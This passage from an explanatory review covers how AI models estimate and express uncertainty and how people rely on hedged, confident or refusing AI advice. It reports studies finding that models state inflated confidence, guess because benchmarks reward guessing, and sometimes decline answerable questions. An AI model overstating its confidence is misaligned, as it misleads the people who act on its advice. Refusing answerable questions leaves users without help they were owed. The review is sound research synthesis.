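Trust is a poor substitute for the other two. In the hurricane experiment, people who read that hurricanes had increased were less likely to believe it if they also read that the evidence was uncertain. The hedged message had this effect even on people who already thought extreme weather was becoming more common, although they rated it as less trustworthy.

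People may rate a figure as uncertain without understanding why it is uncertain, or by how much. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range around the unemployment figure, and changed "somewhat higher or lower" to "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower. Neither change reliably affected how uncertain the figure seemed. People noticed the uncertainty but apparently not how much there was. This may be partly because they had nothing to compare the ranges with, although "slightly" and "a lot" need no comparison. If an advisor calls one estimate slightly uncertain and another deeply uncertain, people could easily treat them alike.

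An advisor also has a reason not to aim for the highest trust. In Undark's interview *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), the researcher Charlotte Dries draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill to argue that scientists should try to be trustworthy rather than merely trusted. Trust is valuable when the person receiving it deserves it and harmful when that person doesn't. By that standard, an advisor that keeps the council's trust by leaving out the ice cliffs has failed, even if it is rated highly.

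The evidence about people's choices is the weakest. Schneider and colleagues asked people how likely they were to base decisions on a figure, but not what they would decide. A councillor who relies less on a sea-level projection might vote for a higher wall to be safe, or vote to postpone the wall until scientists know more, and would answer their question the same way in both cases.

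## Tests of AI models: whether they report their own uncertainty faithfully

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew how uncertain a message was before showing it to anyone. An AI advisor has to estimate its own uncertainty before reporting it. Researchers check these reports in two ways. Tests of *calibration* compare a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Tests of *faithfulness* compare its wording with signs of uncertainty in the model itself, such as whether it gives the same answer when asked again. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time and states it with certainty is faithful but badly calibrated.

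### Three ways to estimate a language model's uncertainty

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The simplest estimate of its uncertainty uses these *token probabilities*. Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product is 0.36. Long answers nearly always have a low product, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, here the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. Token probabilities depend on wording as well as content. A model that always gives the same height, but sometimes writes it as "80 centimetres" and sometimes as "0.8 metres", will look less certain than it is.

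Measuring *agreement across repeated answers* avoids that problem. Researchers ask the same question several times and count the answers that mean the same thing. If seven of ten answers put the rise at about 0.8 metres, the model's confidence in that figure is 70%. This method needs no access to the model's internal workings, but it requires several answers instead of one.

*Verbalized confidence* is the certainty that a model states in its own text, such as "I'm 90% sure" or "probably". It takes almost no extra work to obtain, and it is the only estimate most users see. But the model generates it the same way it generates any other text, so it may not match the other two estimates.

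To check calibration, researchers group answers by stated confidence and compare each group with its success rate. Suppose a model answers 20 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 30 points |
| 60% | 10 | 5 | 10 points |

The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group, which here is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0. An equally accurate model would also score 0 if it gave every answer 55% confidence, because 11 of the 20 answers are correct, but its confidence scores would not help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore often also report the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between each forecast and its outcome.

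Calibration error also depends on how researchers group the forecasts. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) got an error of 0.079 after sorting a set of forecasts into five groups, and 0.211 with the same forecasts in ten groups. Small differences between published figures may therefore mean little.

### Where inflated confidence comes from

Most studies find that models' stated confidence is too high. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial models in their survey of the field, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, and found calibration errors of up to 44%. They also describe a test by the Columbia Journalism Review in which chatbots had to identify news articles from short extracts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

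Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that produce this excess confidence. They asked two small models factual questions and had each rate its confidence in its answers from 0 to 99. On one set of questions, the calibration error was 0.492 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.570 for Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers then took cases in which a model had answered wrongly and replaced the wrong answer with the correct one, leaving the rest of the conversation unchanged. In some of these cases, the model had been very confident in the wrong answer and was much less confident in the correct one.

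Comparing the two versions of each conversation showed that the inflated ratings came from a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers of the network. Fewer than 0.6% of the connections between components were enough to reproduce most of the effect, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of it. Adjusting ten components while the model rated its confidence cut the calibration error to 0.111 for Qwen and 0.020 for Llama.

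The Llama result is less impressive than it looks. A milder adjustment left a larger calibration error (0.063) but gave a better Brier score (0.146 compared with 0.161). The stronger adjustment probably brought the ratings closer to the model's average accuracy but made them worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The largest model Zhao and colleagues tested had 7 billion parameters, so the leading models may work differently.

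### Wording and internal signals

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives them room to express doubt. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, studied seven models on five sets of questions. Another language model rated how decisive each step of the reasoning sounded, from 0 to 1. For an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, accuracy fell from 63% on competition mathematics to 6% on a much harder exam, but its decisiveness rating fell only from 0.83 to 0.68.

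They then compared the wording with three internal signals: token probabilities, agreement across repeated attempts, and a measure that also uses the network's internal activity. The wording had a rank correlation of 0.63 with token probabilities but only 0.10 with agreement (1 would mean the two always rise and fall together). Token probabilities partly reflect word choice, so some of the higher correlation may have little to do with the content. The three signals also gave conflicting results for the same text. A model may have no single level of confidence to report, in which case a developer who wants faithful wording has to choose which measure of confidence it should match.

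Training a model to reason at length can widen the gap between the confidence it expresses and its internal confidence. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B wrote more hesitations and corrections on graduate-level science questions, and the decisiveness of its wording fell from 0.96 to 0.58, but its confidence as measured from internal activity stayed at about 0.92. Prompting models to express their uncertainty faithfully left the average faithfulness score almost unchanged.

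Each model may use hedging words in its own consistent way, in which case users could learn how much confidence a particular model's "perhaps" indicates. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each hedging phrase, they calculated the average agreement among a model's repeated answers when it used that phrase, then used this average to predict the model's agreement on new questions. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 11 points on questions from the same set and 26 points on those from a different set. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent, with average errors of 8 and 12 points.

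Most models seemed to rank their phrases consistently from one set to another, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged sentences and unhedged ones. Without the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A council could therefore learn something from whether its advisor hedges, but much less from its choice between "perhaps" and "probably".

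### Training models to state their confidence

Training can narrow these gaps considerably. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, rewarded a model for each answer according to the confidence p that it stated: 2p − p² if the answer was right and −p² if it was wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p²

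which is highest when p equals q. This makes it a proper scoring rule, like the one for rain forecasts. The calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Before training, the model had stated a confidence above 70% for 89% of its wrong answers. Afterwards it did so for 4%.

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) based training on agreement among a model's own answers instead of on correct answers. They asked the model each question ten times, measured how often its answers agreed, and rewrote the answers with a hedge to match. For example, they used "likely" for agreement of 55% to 70%. They then trained the model on the rewritten answers, and its accuracy dropped by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. The trained model could give strange replies. When asked who directed a film, it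 answered that a certain man was unlikely to have directed it. This reply faithfully expressed a weak guess, but "I don't know" would have been clearer.

| Method | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for accurate confidence (Guo, Gu and colleagues) | Calibration error | 0.383 | 0.049 |
| Adjusting components of Qwen2.5-3B (Zhao and colleagues) | Calibration error | 0.492 | 0.111 |
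| Training OLMo2 13B on matched hedges (Eikema and colleagues) | Faithfulness (1 is perfect, 0.5 means no relation) | 0.52 | 0.78 |

The rows cover different models and questions, so they do not show which method is best. For comparison, simply asking OLMo2 13B to express uncertainty raised its faithfulness only to 0.58.

Developers can also correct a model's answers afterwards, without changing the model. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimated how confident each answer would sound and adjusted that estimate using a record of which earlier answers had been right. A language model then rewrote the answer with hedges that matched the adjusted estimate. This improved calibration by up to 58% across five models. However, language models judged how confident the answers sounded, and human readers may judge them differently.

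Nearly all of these methods need questions with known answers, so developers cannot use those methods on a question such as sea level in 2100. Training on agreement among a model's own answers could be done on such a question, but a model that always repeats one popular projection would learn to report it as certain.

### Whether models use probability words as people do

Even a model with a good estimate has to put it into words that people will understand. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 probability expressions, ten times per expression. They compared the models' answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people and nearly matched them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For most of the other expressions, the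 models' numbers were higher. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it described 50 as a coin flip.

If a model uses "unlikely" for a higher probability than its readers do, "flooding is unlikely" will reassure them too much. The inflation seemed slightly worse for negative words, by about 2 points on average, but Petridis and colleagues consider this difference suggestive rather than established. They also gave the models words without context, but in research they cite by Belem and colleagues, models assigned a higher probability to the same phrase when it accompanied a statement the model rated as true. People do this too, but the effect was much larger in the models.

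Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model converted between numbers and words consistently. They gave the model a number, asked for a matching word, then asked separately what number that word meant. The final number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 27.7 for Llama3-8B. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 on average.

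*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, July 2026) reports a test that is closer to an advisor's work, because the models had to describe risks that someone else had calculated. Nine models received lists of 100 estimates of a single risk, such as the chance of catastrophic floods next year. They had to choose one of seven terms for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the estimate was. The scores, from 0 to 1, measured whether stronger terms went with higher numbers, with a penalty for terms a model never used.

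GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and its choices were close to published ranges, including the IPCC's. For the certainty of the estimate, it scored only 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. The models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", regardless of the numbers. Giving them the exact summary figures did not help, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words rather than doing the arithmetic.

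That low score probably makes the models look worse than they are. The estimates in a list had a standard deviation of at most about 7 percentage points in the most uncertain cases and below 2 in the most certain ones. Calling all of these "somewhat certain" is not very informative, but it is not absurd. GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when the researchers scored the answers by the actual spread of the estimates. None of the lists resembled the ice sheets, where estimates differ because experts use different models, so the test does not show how an AI model would describe such a disagreement.

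### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because training and testing reward it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model's best guess has a chance q of being right, its expected scores are:

- Guess: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q
- "I don't know": 0

Guessing is better whenever q is above zero, so a developer who picks the version of a model with the highest test score will tend to pick one that guesses. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several of the most widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including Humanity's Last Exam and the programming test SWE-bench. It adds that human raters, whose preferences developers use in training, often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

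If a wrong answer lost three points, a guess with probability q of being right would earn q − 3(1 − q), or 4q − 3, points on average, which is positive only when q is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues want the makers of existing tests to change their scoring, because adding a few new tests of honesty would leave the main incentive to guess in place. OpenAI's ranking of responses already implies some penalty, because it places declining to answer above answering wrongly. A model trained mainly on tests without a penalty would learn a rule that differs from this ranking.

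### Questions that have no answer

Tests can also reward restraint by including questions that a model should decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) does this, and reports in its subtitle that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions. Tests of this kind sort unanswerable questions into types, such as those with a false premise, those that depend on taste, and those whose answer is unknown.

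How often a model reports that it cannot answer depends heavily on whether it has been warned that some questions may be unanswerable. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports a multiple-choice medical test that included 162 questions for which the right choice was "I don't know or cannot answer". GPT-6 Sol got 94.6% of the answerable questions right but chose "I don't know" for only 8.6% of the unanswerable ones. A model called Jev chose it for 10.5% of them and picked a specific medical answer for 64%. Nobody had told either model that some questions might be unanswerable. In earlier research with the same test, such a warning raised the share of unanswerable questions for which the older GPT-4o chose "I don't know" from 3.7% to between 44% and 52%.

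Some of these failures are less serious than others. A hundred of the questions were about an organ that does not exist. Jev answered "none of the above" to 38 of them, which is reasonable, but gave specific answers to another 52, which is harder to defend.

Training can greatly raise abstention rates. In *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), Llama3-8B declined 51% of a set of inherently unanswerable questions when a prompt invited it to say that it didn't know, and more than 98% after any of five kinds of training. But a model that declined every question would score 100%, so such a figure means little without a matching test on answerable questions.

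### "I don't know" and "nobody can know"

A count of refusals does not show whether a model declined for the right reason. Some tests make this worse by mixing questions that call for different reasons. For example, the 100 "unknowable" questions in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) include both invented people and future events. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II* (2026) distinguishes the questions in the older SelfAware set, which nobody can answer, from its own 3,000 questions, which have definite answers that the model lacks. But a test with only one kind of question cannot show whether a model tells the two kinds apart.

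*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds of uncertainty together, using more than 3,500 questions. Each of 18 models had to answer, say that the question had no single objective answer, or say that the answer was beyond its own ability. The table gives scores out of 100 on factual questions for some of the models. Each score combines how many cases of uncertainty the model recognised with how rarely it raised a false alarm.

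| Model | Recognising a question with no single answer | Recognising its own limits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72 | 29 |
| Qwen3-8B (without extended reasoning) | 70 | 4 |

The models were better at identifying problems with a question than at recognising their own limits. They often called a question vague or unverifiable when asked which phrase an editor had removed from the Wikipedia page on dragons on a certain leap day, although the page's history contains the answer. On mathematics problems, the largest Qwen3 model's score for recognising its own limits was 85 without extended reasoning and 0 with it. Ren and colleagues suspect that models trained to reason learn to assume that a solution exists, and so attribute their own failures to flaws in the problem.

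In an example of the opposite mistake, one model was asked what people born deaf hear when they think, and it replied that it lacked access to current studies. Either mistake could be expensive for a city, which might give up on a surge record that the harbour authority already has, or pay consultants to find a probability that no glaciologist can supply.

Ren and colleagues then trained a small model on altered mathematics problems, some too hard for it and some with information missing. Its score for recognising its own limits rose from 23 to 54 on mathematics and from 8 to 21 on factual questions. But their category of questions with no single answer groups together sums with a missing number, matters of taste, and questions on which scientists have no consensus. An advisor should ask the user for a missing number, but no reply from the user would settle a scientific question of this kind.

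### Forecasts that nobody can make

Aggarwal comes closest to testing irreducible uncertainty. The test asked twelve leading models whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. The models could give a probability, search the web, or decline on the grounds that no tool or analysis could reliably answer the question. Prices rose in half the cases and fell in the rest.

| What the model saw | Share of responses that gave a forecast |
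|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The question and two prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for something else | 3.5% |

With the full panel, the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.281, slightly worse than the 0.250 that answering "50%" every time would have scored. In a related experiment, Aggarwal replaced every number in the panel with figures from another date. Models gave a forecast in 36.8% of cases with the false panel and 37.6% with the real one, compared with 24.5% when they saw a shorter real panel. The models could read the panels. When a question could be answered from the data shown, they almost always answered, and nearly always correctly.

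They could also recognise that the price was unpredictable when asked. When Aggarwal told them to decide first whether a question was knowable, they called the full-panel questions irreducible 90% of the time and then almost never gave a forecast. That one-paragraph instruction reduced how often they gave forecasts from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6%. This would be a simple precaution for a city whose advisor is used alongside a screen of tide-gauge and satellite readings.

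The headline figure exaggerates the problem because it counts any probability, even 50%, as a failure. Only 7.5% of the responses to the full panel gave a probability at least 15 percentage points from 50%. Telling a client "about 52%" conveys much the same message as saying that the outcome is unpredictable. The models also differed enormously, and the differences were not stable across question sets. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a forecast for 12.5% of one set of unpredictable questions and 86.1% of another.

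Aggarwal also trained a small model on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. The trained model stopped forecasting share prices altogether. But the training failed when the response format left no room to reason. In such formats, one version of the model gave a probability for all 48 of the unpredictable questions it faced. An AI advisor may therefore behave much worse when it has to fill in a box marked "probability" than it does in conversation.

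More importantly, a share price over ten days is irreducibly uncertain, like a coin toss, but not deeply uncertain. Learning to decline such questions would not teach a model what to say when experts disagree about the odds.

### A split that is too crude

Ou and colleagues call the usual division into epistemic and aleatory uncertainty "too crude" for language models, because it doesn't show where in the system the uncertainty arises. They propose four sources: an unclear or incomplete input, the model's learned parameters, the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens, and the procedure that picks a token from those probabilities. An engineer could use this list to decide whether to reword a prompt, train the model further, or make its choice of tokens less random.

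Researchers also use the old terms for different things. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, study aleatory uncertainty in the form of ambiguous questions, such as "Who won the championship in 2024?" They point out that the usual estimates, which compare a model's answers under different readings of the question, also reflect gaps in the model's knowledge. A model with information about only one championship may give the same winner for every reading, which hides the ambiguity. Their alternative counts the readings instead of comparing answers, but it detected ambiguous questions only slightly better than earlier methods, scoring 63 compared with 61 on a scale where guessing scores 50. An advisor can often remove this kind of uncertainty, which the paper describes as irreducible, by asking which championship the user means.

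Guo, Gu and colleagues call a model's confident mistakes "epistemic" and its hesitant ones "aleatoric", though both may come from the model not knowing a fact. Ulmer and colleagues warn that attempts to separate the two kinds of uncertainty are often unreliable in practice, and that either kind can be reducible or irreducible. So if an advisor reported "high aleatoric uncertainty", the city could not tell whether to rephrase its question, distrust the answer or accept that nobody could do better.

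The city could not learn this from the four-source scheme either, because all four sources concern how the system produces its text. A disagreement among glaciologists is a fact about glaciology, so the model can report it only if it has learned about it or looks it up.

Researchers could test this ability with questions on one subject that differ only in how well anyone could know the answer. They could ask how high the water rose in a certain harbour one night in 1987, which the harbour authority has on record; whether next year's highest tide will pass 2.5 metres, for which a long record gives a probability; and whether the Antarctic ice cliffs will collapse by 2100, for which glaciologists have no agreed odds. A good advisor would refer the city to the harbour authority for the 1987 figure, give a probability for the tide, and describe the disagreement about the ice. Specialists would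 have to write and date the answer key, because a question that nobody can answer this year may have an answer by the time researchers test the next model.

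## Experiments with people who receive advice from AI

An AI advisor that reports its uncertainty faithfully helps a city only if the council acts differently as a result. The experiments on human sources mostly measured trust, which is an attitude, but researchers who study AI advice more often measure reliance, which is what people do with the advice. They vary how an AI system expresses doubt, or have it decline to answer, and record whether people follow, check or ignore it.

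### How researchers measure reliance

Many of these experiments use a *judge-advisor* design. A participant (the judge) answers a question, sees the advisor's answer, and then gives a final answer. If the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the *weight of advice*:

(final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a councillor expects the sea to rise by 0.6 metres, receives an AI advisor's estimate of 0.9, and settles on 0.7. The weight of advice is the councillor's change divided by the initial gap between the two estimates, which is 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or one third. It would be 0 if the councillor had ignored the advice and 1 if they had adopted the advisor's figure.

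If a question is too hard for participants to answer alone, researchers often don't ask for an answer before showing the AI's advice. They measure *agreement*, the share of final answers that match the AI's. One person's agreement is weak evidence of reliance, because that person might have given the same answer without help. But if researchers randomly assign people to different versions of the AI, a difference in average agreement shows that the version affected how much people relied on it.

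Neither measure shows whether the reliance was appropriate. For yes-or-no questions on which the AI is right half the time,

accuracy = ½ × (agreement when the AI is right) + ½ × (1 − agreement when it is wrong)

A warning improves accuracy only if it makes people doubt the AI's wrong answers more than its right ones. If it lowers agreement with both by ten percentage points, the two changes cancel and people get as many questions right as before.

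### "I'm not sure" and "there is uncertainty"

*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an influential early experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions. In one group, half of the AI's answers included a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems..."), and in another, half included an impersonal one ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). Compared with people who saw the AI's answers without hedges, the first-person group agreed with the AI less, had less confidence in it and got more questions right. The impersonal wording had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

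The gain in accuracy is a little surprising, because the researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. An exploratory analysis suggests people accepted fewer of the wrong answers. Participants could follow links and search the web, so the hedge probably prompted some of them to check.

An advisor's doubt about the sea barrier is not just its own, so impersonal wording is more accurate, but the weak result for such wording suggests that it may also be less effective. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) suggests otherwise. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 4% of those that began "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The word "maybe" may explain most of the low reliance on the first two. The percentages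 are all multiples of four, so there were probably only about 25 responses per phrase.

People tend to overestimate the accuracy of AI answers that contain no hedges. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people answers with explanations from three language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Given a right answer and a wrong one, they would rate the right one higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 75% to 78% for the models' own token probabilities. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

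People's ratings improved when the wording of an explanation matched the model's internal confidence. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the responses where the two happened to match. But the participants' own answers to the questions did not improve, because although they could tell when to doubt the model, they had no better answer to give. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

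A council that doubts its AI advisor's forecast for the ice cliffs has no better forecast to use, but it can choose a sea wall that can be raised later. A multiple-choice test doesn't offer an option that can be adjusted later, so it can't show whether doubt leads people to make more flexible plans.

### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

A single hedge does not show which part of a long answer is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more specific information about uncertainty helps. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, with answers from GPT-4o-mini that were right half the time. One group saw only the answers. Another saw a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and the last saw the answer with its uncertain words shaded red. Asterisks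 mark statistically significant differences from the group that saw only the answers.

| Display | Agreement with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09* | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 66.9% | 3.96* | 64.6% |
| Shading for each word | 73.0%* | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Shading the uncertain words raised people's agreement with the AI from 83% to 89% when it was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong. By the formula above, the two changes nearly cancelled out. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-by-word marks reassure people. A reader who sees three red words in a paragraph may well conclude that someone has checked the rest.

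Scoring each step left agreement almost unchanged, but people clicked a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%. They seem to have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking.

Something other than the amount of detail may have caused these differences. The displays also looked different, and the word scores came from token probabilities, while the other two came from the model's statements about itself. Token probabilities partly reflect word choice, so some of the red shading probably marked words that a synonym could have replaced. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately left the scores uncalibrated, as they often are in current systems, and better-calibrated scores might have helped people more.

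Shading has a further problem with deep uncertainty, because it can only mark words that are in the answer. If an advisor writes that the sea will rise by 0.8 metres and its model leaves out the collapse of ice cliffs, the answer has no words about ice cliffs to shade.

### When the AI always has an answer

An AI that answers every question may discourage people from admitting their own ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, and the AI was nearly always wrong. In some versions, participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost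 ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (live AI, on request) | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b (recorded AI answers, on request) | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 (also asked for confidence) | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 (reminder of the stakes each time) | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
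| 4 (AI answer shown automatically) | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In the versions without money, people with the AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Some people with the AI must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Yet their average confidence in the second experiment was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without the AI. With money at stake, average confidence was 73.5 with the AI and 37.7 without it. Based on the averages for that version, someone with the AI would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, and someone without it about 8 cents.

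Money made people somewhat more careful. They asked for the AI's answer less often and got more questions right when they had access to it, but they still declined far less often than people without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but the effect was similar with and without the AI.

They argue that because the advice was wrong, following it can't have been sensible delegation. This seems too strong. The participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong, and anyone used to AI systems that are mostly right had some reason to trust this one. Several leading models got most of the same questions right. Whether a usually reliable AI would reduce declining as much is untested, and with such an AI, declining less might be an improvement.

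The experiments still show how much an available answer can reduce a person's willingness to leave a question open. A councillor who would have said that nobody knows what the ice cliffs will do may stop saying so once an AI answers "0.8 metres". The AI in these experiments gave answers without hedging or refusing, so the results do not show whether a hedge or a refusal would have kept more people saying "I don't know".

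### When the AI declines to answer

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how people feel about refusals. They showed 599 Americans an AI's responses to 18 general questions on subjects such as health and law. One group saw nine true answers and nine false ones. In the other groups, the AI refused to answer two or four of the questions. It either gave no explanation, said it could not find enough relevant information, or said it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5.

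The reported averages imply scores of about 3.7 for true answers and 3.0 for false ones, while refusals without a reason scored about 1.2. People rated the false answers as clearly less accurate than the true ones, so they did not simply mistake them for true, but they still preferred a doubtful answer to no answer.

When there were two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. With four refusals, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. As in Schneider and colleagues' experiments, the choice of reason made no clear difference, though "I found conflicting information" gives very little detail about a scientific dispute.

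Nahar and colleagues found no sign that refusing some questions makes an AI's other answers more credible. People rated those answers as no more and no less accurate than the answers of an AI that never refused. On average, refusals did not change people's overall opinion of the system either. But participants who strongly disliked ambiguity, as measured by a short questionnaire, rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher. These participants were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so a developer who removed refusals to please them would expose them to errors they are less able than others to spot.

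Developers who train models to satisfy users would therefore reward guessing, as ordinary test scores do. But every question in the experiment had a known answer, so whenever the AI refused, it failed to give an answer that existed. People might be more forgiving if the AI declined to predict how ice sheets will behave, and less forgiving if they were paying for its advice.

### When the AI gives advice only some of the time

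*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied how an AI's abstention affects people's use of later advice. The 455 participants each made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were good. Participants chose an option, read the AI's message and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had chosen well.

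For one group, the AI always gave advice. The other group read that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help, and for two of the middle four decisions the AI displayed "No advice available." For the last two decisions, both groups received sound advice to switch options, and the researchers counted how often people took it.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
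|---|---|---|
| 115 who rated their own financial skill highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among the other participants could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant. Reactions depended on how skilled people thought they were, with no detectable effect of how well they actually chose before seeing advice.

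Abstention seems to have kept self-perceived experts from becoming less willing to accept advice during the session. When they had chosen badly, their acceptance fell from 57% early in the session to 41% later if the AI always advised, but rose from 61% to 67% if it sometimes abstained. They also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6). Wolczynski and colleagues conclude that people who trust their own judgment get tired of weighing it against a machine's. That may be part of the explanation, but by their own estimate the reduction in effort accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of a rise in acceptance of about 15. Confidence in the AI's recommendations did not clearly increase, which fits Nahar and colleagues' finding that refusals do not make other answers seem more accurate.

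In cases where one group got no advice, the AI told the other group to switch to the other good option, even though they had already picked a good one. This pointless advice might have put off confident participants, which complicates the comparison. Wolczynski and colleagues checked whether participants who met more disagreement later accepted less advice. They found no link, but the study had so few self-perceived experts that they could easily have missed one.

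The AI abstained at random, which kept the quality of its advice the same for both groups. Its silence therefore carried no information, although participants had read that it did. In real use, an AI should abstain when it is likely to be wrong, which would improve its remaining advice and give people a good reason to accept more of it. Participants could also interpret the explanation they read to mean that the AI was silent because they were doing fine without it. Silence about the ice cliffs would mean something different, and a council that saw only "No advice available" would have to guess which meaning applied.

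An AI can also ask the user for missing information before answering, but this may make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people plan purchases, trips and dinners with an AI that either answered at once or first asked two questions about their preferences. Those who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied with the plans. They also spent less time reviewing the plans and more often accepted them unchanged, even when a plan broke one of the stated requirements. They were more likely to accept an error in a part of the plan the AI had asked about. A council whose advisor has asked about its budget could likewise pay less attention to the cost estimate that follows.

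### Why the results differ

The clearest conflict is that the sentence "I'm not sure, but it seems..." lowered agreement with the AI, while the red shading raised it. The task is unlikely to explain the difference, because Villavicencio and colleagues modelled theirs on Kim and colleagues' and also used eight hard medical questions with an AI that was right on half. The form of the warning is a better explanation. The sentence casts doubt on the conclusion, while shading marks only a few words as doubtful and so implies that the rest are reliable. A single score for the whole answer, shown as a bar beside the text, did not reduce agreement either, perhaps because a bar is easier to overlook than a sentence in the text. The way people use AI may also have changed in the two years between the studies. In 2026, many participants who saw no uncertainty display said they checked the answers anyway,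 because AI systems had misled them before.

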